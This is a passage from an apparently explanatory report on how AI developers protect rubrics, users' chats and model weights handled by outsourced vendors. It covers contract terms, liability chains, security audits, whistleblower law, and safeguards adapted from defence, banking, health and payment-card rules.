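| Freelancers at home | The vendor can't see the room and may not know who is at the keyboard | Widest choice of specialists, but chatbot use is hard to prevent | Low fixed costs, and projects can start and stop within days |
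| Staff in a vendor's office | The vendor can ban phones and check who comes in | Easier to train and supervise, but fewer rare specialists | Rent and supervisors, even when there is little work |
| The developer's own staff | No vendor holds a copy, and the developer does the vetting | Annotators can ask the people who train the model | Highest if the work comes in short bursts |

Freelancers leaked the Roomba images and rent out accounts, but they do a lot of the work, so more leaks among them need not mean that they leak at a higher rate. The Sama office workers in Nairobi who reviewed footage from Meta's glasses described it to journalists, but nothing suggests they published any of it. This one case doesn't show that offices are safer in general.

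An office creates a risk when the vendor loses a contract. If the vendor lays off a whole team at short notice, as Sama did in Nairobi, many people leave with fresh knowledge of a client's work and possibly a grievance. RAND's experts thought even amateur attackers could easily exploit former employees. Longer notice and severance pay would cost money but give people a reason to keep quiet.

Staff who work in an office may still not know the rules, and they can't easily follow a confidentiality agreement if they have no copy to consult. Okinyi, Oyange and colleagues (2026) studied the working conditions of content moderators at outsourcing companies in Kenya and Nigeria. They used European data protection law to obtain employment contracts and non-disclosure agreements that the companies had never given to the workers concerned.

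In-house work isn't necessarily more expensive per hour. Mercor passes roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so when an annotator earns $50 an hour, the developer pays about $75. It could spend the other $25 on an employee's benefits and desk. But if the developer needs a cardiologist for only three weeks a year, a full-time one would cost about 17 times as much per useful hour, unless it had other work for them.

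The best choice therefore depends on the material. Freelancers can work on invented prompts and routine images at home, as long as they have named accounts that expire. Workers who handle real users' conversations should at least use a remote desktop on the developer's own platform, and a supervised room is worth paying for when the conversations concern health or sex. Guidelines for an unannounced model should stay with the developer's own staff, who probably already know about the model.

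## What do contracts and security certificates guarantee?

A developer usually can't watch a vendor's staff at work, so it relies on paperwork. In a contract, the vendor promises to protect the developer's material and accepts some liability if it doesn't. In a security certificate or audit report, an outside auditor vouches for the vendor's protections. The contract can't stop a leak, but it affects who pays for one. It also gets harder to enforce with each additional company or freelancer that handles the material.

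### What European law requires in writing

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets minimum terms for outsourcing work on personal data. Under the GDPR, the company that decides why and how to use the data is the controller, and a firm that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. When OpenAI pays a vendor to rate users' chats, OpenAI is normally the controller and the vendor is a processor.

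Under Article 28 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), their written contract must describe the work, its purpose and duration, and the kinds of data and people involved. The processor also has to promise to:

- use the data only on the controller's documented instructions
- make everyone who handles the data commit to confidentiality
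- take appropriate security measures
- bring in another processor only with the controller's written permission, and on the same data protection terms
- help the controller respond when people exercise their rights, for example by asking for a copy of their data
- help the controller meet its own duties on security, breach reporting and risk assessment
- delete or return the data at the end, whichever the controller chooses, unless the law requires the processor to keep it
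- give the controller the information it needs to check all this, and allow audits and inspections.

Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor that hires a second processor remains fully liable to the controller if the second one breaks the rules. But Article 28 doesn't require the first processor to have enough money or insurance to pay. It also doesn't protect rubrics or model weights that contain no personal data, so for those a developer depends on the terms it negotiates.

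### How the promises weaken down the chain

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish standard terms for their suppliers, though a large data vendor may have negotiated different ones.

**Confidentiality and permitted use.** Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) lets a supplier share confidential information only with people who need it and have a legal duty to keep it secret. The supplier also needs Anthropic's consent to share the information with other developers of large language models. If an annotator pastes an Anthropic rubric into ChatGPT, the supplier has probably broken its contract. But Anthropic has to find out before it can act. The annotator's agreement is usually with the supplier, and someone working through a rented account may not have signed one.

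OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) requires physical security wherever someone can access OpenAI's data, and lists measures such as visitor logs, escorts and round-the-clock video surveillance. Few freelancers could provide these at home, so a vendor that employs freelancers would need an exception or a lenient interpretation of the rule.

**Subcontractors.** Anthropic requires its written consent before a supplier subcontracts any work. OpenAI's data processing terms for suppliers (2023) give general permission but require 30 days' notice before a new subcontractor handles its data, and OpenAI can object for any reason.

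A list of subcontractors can leave out most of the people who do the work. Scale AI's *Scale Subprocessors* (2024) names 22 outside services and five affiliated companies that may have access to customers' data. They include TeleworkPH, a labelling firm in the Philippines, the session-recording tool FullStory, and chat software. The list doesn't mention Scale AI's freelancers. Scale AI may regard them as people working under its own authority, whom the GDPR treats differently from separate processors. Either way, clients can't learn from the list who reads their data.

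The wording also gets looser from the law to the contracts. The GDPR requires the "same" data protection obligations for a second processor. OpenAI asks its suppliers to impose "substantially the same" ones, and in its *Data Processing Addendum* it promises customers that its subcontractors have "comparable" ones. These differences may never matter, but lawyers could argue over each of them after a leak.

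Under its 2023 terms, OpenAI can audit a supplier if the law or a regulator requires an audit, or if OpenAI reasonably suspects a violation. It normally gives ten business days' notice unless it suspects a data breach. Its 2025 terms also allow reviews on reasonable notice until a year after the contract ends. Advance notice gives a careless vendor time to close publicly accessible links before an inspection. A developer usually has to go through the vendor to inspect a subcontractor, because the developer has no contract with the subcontractor.

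**Breach notice.** Both developers require suppliers to report a breach within 48 hours. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026), written for consultancies and similar firms, allow only 24. The period starts when the supplier learns of the breach, which may be long after the leak, and it restarts at each company. If a subcontractor takes 48 hours to tell the vendor and the vendor takes another 48 to tell the developer, the developer learns of the breach four days after the subcontractor did.

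Evidence of a breach may be gone by the time the client learns of it. Anthropic requires suppliers to keep access logs for at least 90 days, but the Roomba images had been online for about two years when iRobot learned of them. OpenAI's 2023 terms bar a supplier from telling others about a breach without OpenAI's agreement, except for the police where the law requires it and other customers whose own information is affected. Users therefore depend mainly on OpenAI to tell them.

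**Return and deletion.** Suppliers to either company must return or destroy its material when the contract ends and, if asked, certify that they have done so. The certificate is only a signed statement, and the person signing it may not know that a former annotator saved a copy.

OpenAI's terms conflict on backups. The 2023 document requires suppliers to make every copy unrecoverable, while the 2025 one lets them delete backups later, on their own schedule. The 2023 document takes precedence in a conflict, so the stricter rule probably applies. Anthropic's *Independent Contractor Agreement* (2026) lets individuals who work directly for the company keep confidential information in routine backups. Their duty of confidentiality ends five years after the contract starts, unless both sides renew it. A contractor could then still have the information in a backup without a contractual duty to keep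 it secret.

Anthropic's supplier agreement requires suppliers to report a change of control within 30 days after it happens. A rival could therefore run a supplier for a month before Anthropic is told. The agreement doesn't define "control", so a deal like Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI might not count. Anthropic can end the contract at any time.

Both developers also try to limit what people take to a competitor. Under OpenAI's 2026 terms, a consultancy's staff need approval to do similar work for another AI lab at the same time. Anthropic bars individual contractors from doing similar work for competitors for up to six months after their contracts end. California generally doesn't enforce such bans once the work is over, so Anthropic may be unable to enforce its ban against contractors there.

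### Who pays after a leak

Many contracts cap each side's liability to the other at the fees paid. In a hypothetical example, a developer pays a vendor $8 million for a project, the vendor pays a subcontractor $1 million for part of the work, and the subcontractor pays one freelancer $4,000. The freelancer posts a folder of users' chats and secret test tasks online. The developer then spends $10 million on notices and credit monitoring for 200,000 users, at $50 each, and another $10 million on new test tasks.

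If every contract has a cap equal to the fees, and everyone pays in full, the $20 million loss falls as follows:

| Party | The most it owes | What it recovers from the next party | Its share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | – | $8,000,000 | $12,000,000 |
| Vendor | $8,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $7,000,000 |
| Subcontractor | $1,000,000 | $4,000 | $996,000 |
| Freelancer | $4,000 | – | $4,000 |

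The person who caused the leak owes $4,000, one five-thousandth of the loss, and probably won't pay even that, because suing someone abroad would cost far more. The risk of losing future work deters most freelancers more than the risk of a lawsuit.

Anthropic's agreement with supplier firms has a cap like this, but it doesn't apply to breaches of confidentiality, privacy and security. In the example, the vendor would then owe the whole $20 million. But if the vendor had only $5 million in cash and $5 million in insurance that covered the leak, the developer could recover at most $10 million, and collecting it might bankrupt the vendor.

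The standard agreement requires general liability insurance of at least $1 million per incident and another $1 million of umbrella cover. These policies mainly cover injuries and property damage. The standard requirements don't include data breach insurance, though Anthropic can demand more cover in the order for a particular project. A developer that expects a small vendor to pay for a large leak should require data breach insurance and check the amount.

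If a supplier causes a data breach by failing to follow OpenAI's 2025 terms, it must repay the cost of notifying people and monitoring their credit, up to any limit in the main contract. Anthropic's agreement with individuals caps their liability at what Anthropic owes them for the work in question, with no exception for leaks. Another clause makes them liable for all losses from any breach of the agreement, and the agreement doesn't specify which clause prevails.

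The users in the example can't claim under any of this if the contract follows Anthropic's standard terms, which give rights only to the two companies that sign. They would have to rely on privacy law or sue for negligence.

### When does a guideline count as a trade secret?

A developer can also sue someone it has no contract with, such as a competitor that obtained its rubrics, if the material is a trade secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies only if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner took "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. EU law has a similar condition. Courts look at whether the owner used confidentiality agreements, restricted access and marked documents as confidential, but they don't require the measures to be perfect.

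Open links could weaken such a claim. If Google sued a competitor for using the Bard manuals that Scale AI left open, the competitor could argue that anyone with the link could have read them. Google could answer that it had shared the manuals under a confidentiality agreement and was not responsible for the vendor's carelessness. That answer would be much less convincing if Google had known about the links and done nothing. The manuals would no longer be secret if enough people in the industry had already read them, however careful Google had been.

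Some American courts have found that an owner who shared information under a confidentiality agreement lost trade secret protection when the agreement expired. Anthropic's five-year limit for individual contractors is therefore a risk for any technique that stays valuable longer.

On 3 September 2025 Scale AI sued Mercor and its own former head of engagement management, Eugene Ling, under trade secret law in a federal court in California. It alleged that Ling had downloaded more than 100 documents about customer strategy and other confidential matters to a personal Google Drive while in contact with Mercor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025). It also alleged that he had met Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, while still working for Scale AI.

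Mercor said Ling had told it about old documents in his personal drive, but that it had never opened them and had no interest in Scale AI's secrets. It said it had offered to have Ling destroy the files and was waiting for an answer, according to TechCrunch's *Scale AI is suing a former employee and rival Mercor*. Scale AI would have found the offer hard to accept, because destroying the files could have destroyed evidence of what Ling took.

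Law360's page tracking the suit, *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025), lists no ruling or settlement. If the case goes to trial, Mercor could point to project documents that Scale AI had left open to anyone with the link until June of that year. Although the suit concerns different documents, these could help Mercor argue that Scale AI was generally careless with confidential material.

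A later case in the same court suggests that it is hard to hold the new employer responsible. Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of hiring away its staff and encouraging them to steal secrets, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again in June. She found that asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging them to steal trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Scale AI may have a stronger case against Ling, who allegedly took files, than against Mercor, which says it never looked at them.

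### What ISO 27001 and SOC 2 examine

OpenAI requires its suppliers to have an independent security audit, such as ISO 27001 or SOC 2 Type 2, at least once a year.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company has to identify its risks, choose protections against them, assign responsibility for those protections, and regularly check and improve the system. An outside certifier audits the system and issues a certificate, which normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The certificate covers only the part of the company that it chose to have audited, which may be a single office or product.

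An independent accounting firm writes a SOC 2 report under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company being audited describes its system and controls, and the firm assesses them against up to five sets of criteria. Security is compulsory, while availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy are optional. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

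For example, OpenAI requires that people who leave a project lose their access within one business day. For a Type I report, an auditor might check that the vendor has a suitable procedure. For a Type II report, the auditor might pick 25 of the 300 people who left in the past six months and compare the dates they left with the dates they lost access. If six of the 300 had kept their access, the sample would have a 59% chance of missing all of them.

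A customer also has to check what the report covers. OpenAI announced a SOC 2 report for the first half of 2025 that covered its API and the Enterprise, Edu and Team versions of ChatGPT. The announcement didn't list the Free, Plus and Pro plans, whose chats OpenAI may use for training. A vendor's report can also leave out its subcontractors. The auditor may note failures in the report that a badge on the vendor's website won't show. OpenAI's 2025 terms let it ask a vendor for a summary or for the full report, which is far more useful.

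Neither audit is designed to find out whether annotators photograph their screens, rent out their accounts or paste tasks into chatbots. An auditor may check that the vendor verifies identities, but won't normally observe freelancers at work to confirm who is typing. The audits also don't establish whether a company could resist a skilled foreign intelligence service. They are most useful for ruling out vendors that lack basic controls, as long as the auditor actually carried out the checks.

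### The allegations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up valued at $300 million, sold software meant to speed up certification. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, alleged in the post *Delve* (2026) that the company produced false evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them and skipped major requirements. According to the post, Delve's "US-based auditors" were really Indian firms that approved reports without proper checks.

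Delve disputed the claims and said its reports resembled each other because they used standard industry templates, according to Inc. Several customers, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to competitors. Templates could explain why two companies' reports describe similar controls, but not the invented evidence the writer alleged.

Blake Oliver, who wrote about the case in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, hadn't verified the allegations but found them specific enough to take seriously. He argued that the industry had already turned SOC 2 into a box-ticking exercise. The company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, and often wants the report mainly because a customer asked for one. If the customer never reads it, a careful audit has little commercial advantage over a careless one.

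LiteLLM, the program through which attackers reached Mercor, had used Delve for its security certification and switched to a competitor after the attack. This doesn't show that LiteLLM's certificates were false or that a better audit would have prevented the attack. A good auditor might have caught some weaknesses in LiteLLM's release system but could easily have missed others. A developer should therefore treat a supplier's certificate as a reason to ask further questions, such as who the auditor was and what they tested.

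### Can a confidentiality clause silence a worker?

Labour advocates object that confidentiality clauses stop workers from reporting abuse. An annotator may want to report unpaid wages, distressing material or footage of people who never agreed to be filmed, but it is hard to do so without describing the work. The Sama workers who talked about Meta's glasses took that risk less than two months before the company's mass redundancies.

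Mercor lets its contractors describe a project in general terms, such as writing coding problems that a model couldn't solve, but they may not discuss specifics, share screenshots or suggest they worked for one of its clients. Those rules are reasonable for a LinkedIn profile, but a worker could read them as also banning complaints to a regulator.

Anthropic's agreement with individual contractors lets them disclose confidential information if a law or court requires it, but they normally have to notify Anthropic first. The agreement doesn't mention voluntary reports of wrongdoing. It also requires contractors to follow a code of conduct, but the published version of the agreement has a placeholder instead of a link to the code.

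The law overrides such clauses in some cases. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people from liability under US trade secret law when they confidentially tell an American official or a lawyer about a trade secret to report a suspected violation of law. This applies to contractors as well as employees. A company must mention the protection in its confidentiality agreement with a worker, or refer there to a policy that explains it. Otherwise, it can't claim extra damages or legal fees from that worker in a trade secret case.

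American labour law also protects employees who discuss their pay and conditions with each other or with journalists. It doesn't cover independent contractors, which is how vendors classify most annotators.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive is broader. It covers freelancers and subcontractors' staff who report violations of EU law in certain fields, including data protection, and a contract can't take these rights away. Workers can report to their company or directly to the authorities. The directive protects going to the press only in some circumstances, for instance if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report.

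A worker in Nairobi may get little help from either law. The American protection applies to reports to American officials, so it wouldn't clearly cover a complaint to Kenya's data protection commissioner, and the EU directive often won't cover a Kenyan worker at a Kenyan company. A developer can fill much of this gap by requiring a clause in every contract down the chain that lets workers describe illegal or unsafe work to a regulator, lawyer or union in any country, while still forbidding them to publish users' images, chats or the developer's test tasks. The clause would help only if the vendor also gave workers a copy of the contract.

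## Which safeguards from defence, banking and health outsourcing fit AI development?

Military suppliers, banks, hospitals and shops handed sensitive material to outsiders long before AI developers did. The rules in these sectors often go beyond what two companies would agree between themselves. A defence supplier can lose the right to bid for work, and a regulator can fine a hospital's subcontractor even if the hospital has never dealt with it. But each rule suits a particular kind of work, and some fail when applied to annotators or model weights.

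### Defence: a fixed list and an assessor

The Pentagon's suppliers hold a lot of information that is sensitive but not classified, such as technical drawings. The US government calls it controlled unclassified information (CUI). Companies that hold it must meet the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency. These include screening people before giving them access, protecting systems when someone leaves, and enforcing safeguards at "alternate work sites", which include employees' homes.

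The Pentagon set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether suppliers really do this. It has three levels.

| Level | What the supplier holds | What it must meet | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a government contract | 15 basic requirements | The supplier, every year |
| 2 | CUI | All 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171 | The supplier or an outside assessor, every three years |
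| 3 | CUI that needs protection from the most capable attackers | The same 110, plus 24 stricter ones | Government assessors, every three years |

The final rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (Federal Register, 2024), bars officials from awarding or extending a contract that requires CMMC unless the supplier has a current pass. Subcontractors at every tier that handle the protected information also need one. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) reports that the Pentagon expected about 35% of its suppliers to need an outside assessment at Level 2.

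CMMC started in November 2025 with self-assessments. Outside assessments were due to follow a year later, but the Pentagon suspended them in July 2026. Some small suppliers had told Reuters that compliance was costing them hundreds of thousands of dollars (CNA, *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*). The 110 requirements still apply, and the Pentagon enforces them through self-assessments and some government checks (National Law Review, *CMMC Phase 2*). The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants the programme to depend less on checks at a single point in time (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026).

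Suppliers told Congress on 18 November about another problem with CMMC, which works only if someone has correctly marked which information is sensitive. When the marking is unclear, a supplier may have to secure everything it receives. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that one five-person company was quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass a Level 2 assessment, or nearly $40,000 per person. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a manufacturing company in Georgia, said that customers tell her to share only what a subcontractor needs, but that blacking out parts of an engineering drawing removes details the subcontractor works from.

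Annotation has the same problem. A developer can easily mark a labelling guideline as confidential, but it can't reliably tell which of a million chats mention an illness until a person or a program has read them all, so it has to treat every chat as sensitive. An assessor would have to consider 1,000 homes if 1,000 annotators downloaded the chats at home, but could concentrate on the developer's own platform if they worked there. Two of the witnesses proposed a similar secure online workspace for defence, where suppliers could use sensitive information without building systems to store it.

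Weights suit this kind of assessment much better because the developer knows exactly which file is sensitive and relatively few organisations hold it. Level 2 would still be too weak for a model that foreign governments want to steal, since NIST wrote the stricter requirements used at Level 3 with such attackers in mind. The Pentagon estimates that Level 3 would cost a small business $2.7 million to set up and $490,000 a year to maintain, on top of the cost of Level 2 (Greenberg Traurig, 2025). That would be a large expense for a data vendor's subcontractor but a small one for a company that runs leading AI models. Neither level's requirements deal with distillation, which doesn't require access to the weights file.

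Section 1513 of the defence policy law that Congress passed in December 2025 orders the Pentagon to extend this approach to AI through a security framework that builds on CMMC as far as feasible. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, lists model weights, the data used to develop a model and the software used to evaluate it among the things to protect. The framework must also cover insiders and data poisoning. Its strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, should offer protection similar to that of national security systems.

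The law sets no deadline for implementing the framework, though it required a progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The framework covers AI that the Pentagon acquires, and it binds companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon. It probably wouldn't apply to a data vendor whose only contract is with the developer, unless the new rules extend the requirements to subcontractors, as CMMC does.

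### Defence: clearing people and buildings

The US government investigates each person before giving them access to classified information. Applicants fill in a long questionnaire on matters such as past addresses, foreign contacts and debts. Investigators check the answers, officials decide whether to grant a clearance, and the government continues to monitor those who receive one. To read a particular document, a cleared person also needs a work-related reason, known as a "need to know".

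The employer needs a facility clearance, for which the government examines who owns and runs the company and whether a foreign owner could influence it. The company must report later changes, such as a new owner.

Personnel clearance is practical when a fairly small number of people stay in their jobs for years and live where a government can investigate them. Suppose vetting takes three months and costs $2,000 per person (both figures are invented). Vetting 1,000 annotators for a ten-week project would cost $2 million, and the project would end before the first results arrived. Vetting the 50 engineers who can reach a model's weights would cost $100,000, and most of them would still be in the job long after the vetting finished.

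An AI developer can't order security clearances for its staff, because the government grants them only for work that involves classified information. Clearances also normally require American citizenship, which would rule out most annotators and many AI researchers. But a developer can copy parts of the clearance system for the people who guard its weights, such as repeated background checks and the need-to-know rule. A Senate bill introduced in September 2026, S. 5601, would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and prevent the theft of weights, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*.

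The ownership check in a facility clearance would be more useful for data vendors than the vetting of individuals. A developer would check for competitors among a vendor's owners, as the government checks for foreign ones. The developer could require the vendor to give notice before a rival buys a stake, and to say which managers know the developer's plans. Anthropic's standard terms let a supplier wait until 30 days after a change of control to give notice. Advance notice would have given Scale AI's other clients time to withdraw their most sensitive projects before Meta bought 49% of the company, though it wouldn't have stopped the purchase.

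### Microsoft's digital escorts

The Pentagon lets only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents handle its most sensitive unclassified data. In July 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft had nevertheless used engineers in China to help maintain the cloud systems that held such data. The practice had gone on for nearly a decade. Some of the data directly supported military operations.

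Microsoft had engineers all over the world when it began selling cloud services to the government. Indy Crowley, a manager who negotiated with officials, told ProPublica that the Pentagon had raised the possibility of hiring Americans to do the maintenance. He said this would have made the move to the cloud too expensive, and that supervising the foreign engineers was "the path of least resistance".

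The supervisors, known as digital escorts, were Americans with security clearances who worked for Microsoft's contractors. When an engineer in China opened a request to fix something, an escort in the United States took it on and met the engineer in a video call. The engineer described the job and sent the commands, and the escort pasted them into the Pentagon's system. The escort met the staffing rule for entering the commands, even though the engineer in China had written them.

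Many escorts couldn't tell what the commands did. One contractor, Insight Global, advertised the job with pay starting at $18 an hour. The job required a "secret" clearance, but technical skills were only "highly preferred" or "nice to have". An escort there said the team of about 50 dealt with Microsoft's China-based staff hundreds of times a month. Of whether the work is malicious, the escort said "we really can't tell". Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said an escort wouldn't know if a script with a harmless name did something harmful. He thought the damage would be limited, and that the escort at least provided a recording and a witness.

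NIST's guidance on maintenance in government offices calls for escorts who are both cleared and "technically qualified". A clearance is easy to verify, but it takes another expert to judge whether an escort understands a firewall command.

Microsoft told ProPublica that it had followed government requirements and that its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems. It said the escorts received training and that it relied on an internal review process and automated code checks. Insight Global said it assessed candidates' technical abilities. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's IT agency at first couldn't find anyone who had heard of the escorts. The agency later defended the arrangement, saying the experts only gave guidance to authorised administrators.

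Microsoft also said it had told the government about the escorts. But a security plan it had submitted to the Pentagon, which ProPublica obtained in August 2025, didn't mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China. Microsoft declined to comment on the omission.

By then Microsoft had stopped using China-based engineers for the Pentagon. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the programme "was designed to comply with contracting rules" but had exposed the department to unacceptable risk. According to ProPublica, he announced a letter of concern to Microsoft, an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything in the code. It isn't known whether any of them misused the access.

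In September the Pentagon barred the use of staff from adversarial countries and required escorts to be technically qualified in the system they supervise. ProPublica reported that cloud companies must also keep logs that identify the escort and the engineer, the engineer's country and the commands run. Microsoft said it was committed to meeting the new requirements. In December Congress passed a law banning people based in China and other adversarial countries from Pentagon IT work (Dudley and Burke, 2025, *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*).

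Similarly, a rented Outlier account formally meets a data vendor's staffing rule even though someone other than the account holder is using it. The remedy is to check who is doing the work as well as who signed up.

Supervision is easier in annotation than it was at Microsoft, because a guard needs no technical training to notice someone photographing a screen. Someone supervising access to model weights has to understand what an engineer is doing. If a cloud company requires a second person to approve each command on machines that hold a model, the developer could test the approvers by occasionally submitting a harmless command that breaks the rules. If they approve 15 out of 20 of these test commands, requiring a second person's approval adds little security.

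### Banking: registers, exit plans and supervisors

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers the computing services they buy from outside suppliers. It aims to keep these firms running if a supplier fails, so it deals more with dependence on suppliers than with keeping data secret.

Each bank must keep a register of all its contracts for such services and make it available to its supervisor. For services that support "critical or important functions", the register also covers the subcontractors behind them. The supplier must tell the bank in advance about any important change to its subcontractors. The bank can object, and can end the contract if the supplier goes ahead anyway.

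A bank must also have and test an exit plan for those services, showing how it would move the work to another supplier or do it itself. The contract must give the bank a transition period in which the old supplier keeps working.

Supervisors use the registers to find suppliers that many banks depend on. In November 2025, the EU's financial authorities named 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The authorities can inspect these companies and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection or information request can be fined daily, for up to six months, at up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover.

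An AI developer can keep a register without any regulator. A register for labelling would list each vendor and subcontractor, what material they hold, when their access ends, and which outside software they use. If five developers combined their registers, they might find that their separate vendors all relied on LiteLLM. But competitors have little reason to share their registers, and no supervisor collects them as financial supervisors do. DORA's supervisors examine several of the companies that host AI models, but they do so to protect the financial system rather than the weights.

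Exit plans need less outside help, but a developer's plan has to protect secrecy as well as meet DORA's goal of keeping the service running. For annotation, the plan could name a second vendor that has already completed a small test project, set the hour at which every account closes, and list the guidelines and datasets the old vendor must return. It should also include a budget for notice and severance pay. With such a plan, a developer could leave within days if a competitor bought its vendor.

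For weights, the developer would stop sending decryption keys to the old host, replace any login details the host had seen, and move its customers' requests elsewhere. The last step requires spare computers. If four hosts each handle a quarter of the requests and the developer drops one, each of the other three has to handle a third more. An exit plan makes the developer less reluctant to leave a host it no longer trusts, but it can't recover a copy the host has already made.

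AI developers also have to help their own customers leave. The US General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, issued a contract clause on language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers the transfer and deletion of government data and planning for the end of the contract, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). A company that sells a service built on another firm's model remains responsible even if it doesn't control that model, so it has to get matching promises from the developer.

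### Health: duties that follow the data

The American health privacy law HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act) applies to hospitals, doctors and health insurers, among others. If a hospital sends patient records to a transcription company, that company is its "business associate". The two must sign a contract that limits what the company may do with the records and requires it to protect them and report breaches.

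If the transcription company stores the records with a cloud company, the cloud company is a business associate too. Since a rule change in 2013, the government has been able to penalise it directly for breaking the security rules, whatever its contract says. By contrast, when an AI developer's vendor hires a subcontractor to handle a rubric, the subcontractor usually has no direct obligations to the developer.

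HIPAA also makes it harder to leave freelancers out of the chain of obligations. Anyone who works under a company's direct control is part of its workforce, even if unpaid, and the company must train them and discipline them for violations. Someone outside that control who handles patient data for the company is normally a business associate and needs a contract. Under a similar rule, a data vendor would have to classify its annotators as one or the other.

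HIPAA's deadlines for reporting breaches are too long for AI development. A business associate has up to 60 days after discovering a breach to report it, and the hospital then has up to 60 more to tell patients. If the breach happens at a subcontractor, patients could wait 180 days. OpenAI and Anthropic already require their suppliers to report within 48 hours.

Direct liability works only if a regulator can find the company and make it pay. The US health department would struggle to collect a fine from a small labelling firm in Nairobi, let alone from a freelancer using a rented account. Cloud companies that host weights are easy to find and able to pay, but HIPAA protects people's health information, so it wouldn't normally cover a stolen model file. A developer can imitate part of the rule by requiring every subcontractor to sign an agreement directly with the developer, which could then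 sue the subcontractor without going through the vendor.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sign business associate agreements with some health customers, so they have the same role as the transcription company. If one of them passed patients' chats from those customers to a data vendor, the vendor would take on HIPAA duties as well. Someone who asks a consumer chatbot about an illness generally gets no HIPAA protection, because the request doesn't come through a hospital or insurer.

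### Payment cards: replacing the secret

Shops often need to recognise a card without knowing its number, for instance to give a refund. With tokenisation, the card number goes to a payment company, which stores it in a well-protected database and gives the shop a random substitute called a token. For a refund, the shop sends back the token and the payment company looks up the card. A thief who copies the shop's records gets tokens that are useless elsewhere. The shop also has fewer systems to secure under the card industry's standard, PCI DSS, because its records no longer contain real card numbers.

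This works because the shop's staff can do their jobs without the card number. An annotator who rates an answer to a medical question, however, has to read the question. A developer can replace the patient's name with "Person 1" throughout, but has to leave the symptoms in.

Tokens are a better way to protect annotators' own records. An identity-checking company could keep the passport scan and give the vendor only a reference number, the token, and the result of the check.

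A chip can't run a model on random substitutes for its weights, even with confidential computing. But most users need only an API key, which resembles a payment token because it lets the holder use something stored elsewhere and the developer can cancel it. Unlike a payment token, a stolen API key works for the thief until the developer notices.

### How well each safeguard fits

The last column covers only what AI developers have made public, so some may use more of these safeguards than it shows.

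| Safeguard | Origin | Fit for labelling work | Fit for weights | Known use by an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment against a fixed list, at every tier | Defence (CMMC, NIST SP 800-171) | Partial: works for a vendor's office or a central platform, not for 1,000 homes | Good, if the list is strict enough for state-backed attackers | Partial: OpenAI requires yearly supplier audits, but to general standards such as ISO 27001 |
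| Personnel clearance | Defence | Poor: too slow, and most annotators would be ineligible | Good for a small, stable group | Partial: users of Anthropic's Claude Gov need one |
| Checks on a supplier's owners | Defence (facility clearance) | Good, if the developer looks for competitors | Good, though some hosts are openly competitors | Partial: Anthropic requires notice, but only after a change of control |
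| Supervisors who understand the work | Defence (rules for escorts) | Good in a secure room, poor at home | Good, if the supervisor is as skilled as the engineer | Partial: Anthropic uses approval by a second employee |
| Register of suppliers and subcontractors | Banking (DORA) | Good, but it must include freelancers and shared software | Good: the list is short | Partial: OpenAI requires notice of new subcontractors that handle its data |
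| Tested exit plan | Banking (DORA) | Good, but people remember what they read | Good, but it can't recover a copy | Partial: OpenAI and Anthropic require return or deletion, with no published test of a full exit |
| Supervision of critical suppliers | Banking (DORA) | Would suit the largest vendors, but needs a public authority | Would suit the largest hosts, but needs a public authority | None: a developer can't set this up alone |
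| Direct duties for subcontractors | Health (HIPAA) | Good for companies, weak for freelancers abroad | Good, through direct agreements | Yes, for some health customers' data; no public example for rubrics or weights |
| Tokens in place of the secret | Payment cards | Poor for content, good for names and annotators' identity documents | Impossible for the host; an API key does a similar job for users | Partial: OpenAI masks personal details, and most developers sell access by API |

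## What do privacy, AI and national security laws require?

Most laws that apply to outsourced AI material protect either model weights or personal data. AI laws in California, New York and the EU deal with the weights of the most advanced models. Privacy laws and an American national security rule restrict who may see users' chats and in which countries. These laws mostly do not cover labelling guidelines.

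### Model weights in California, New York and the EU

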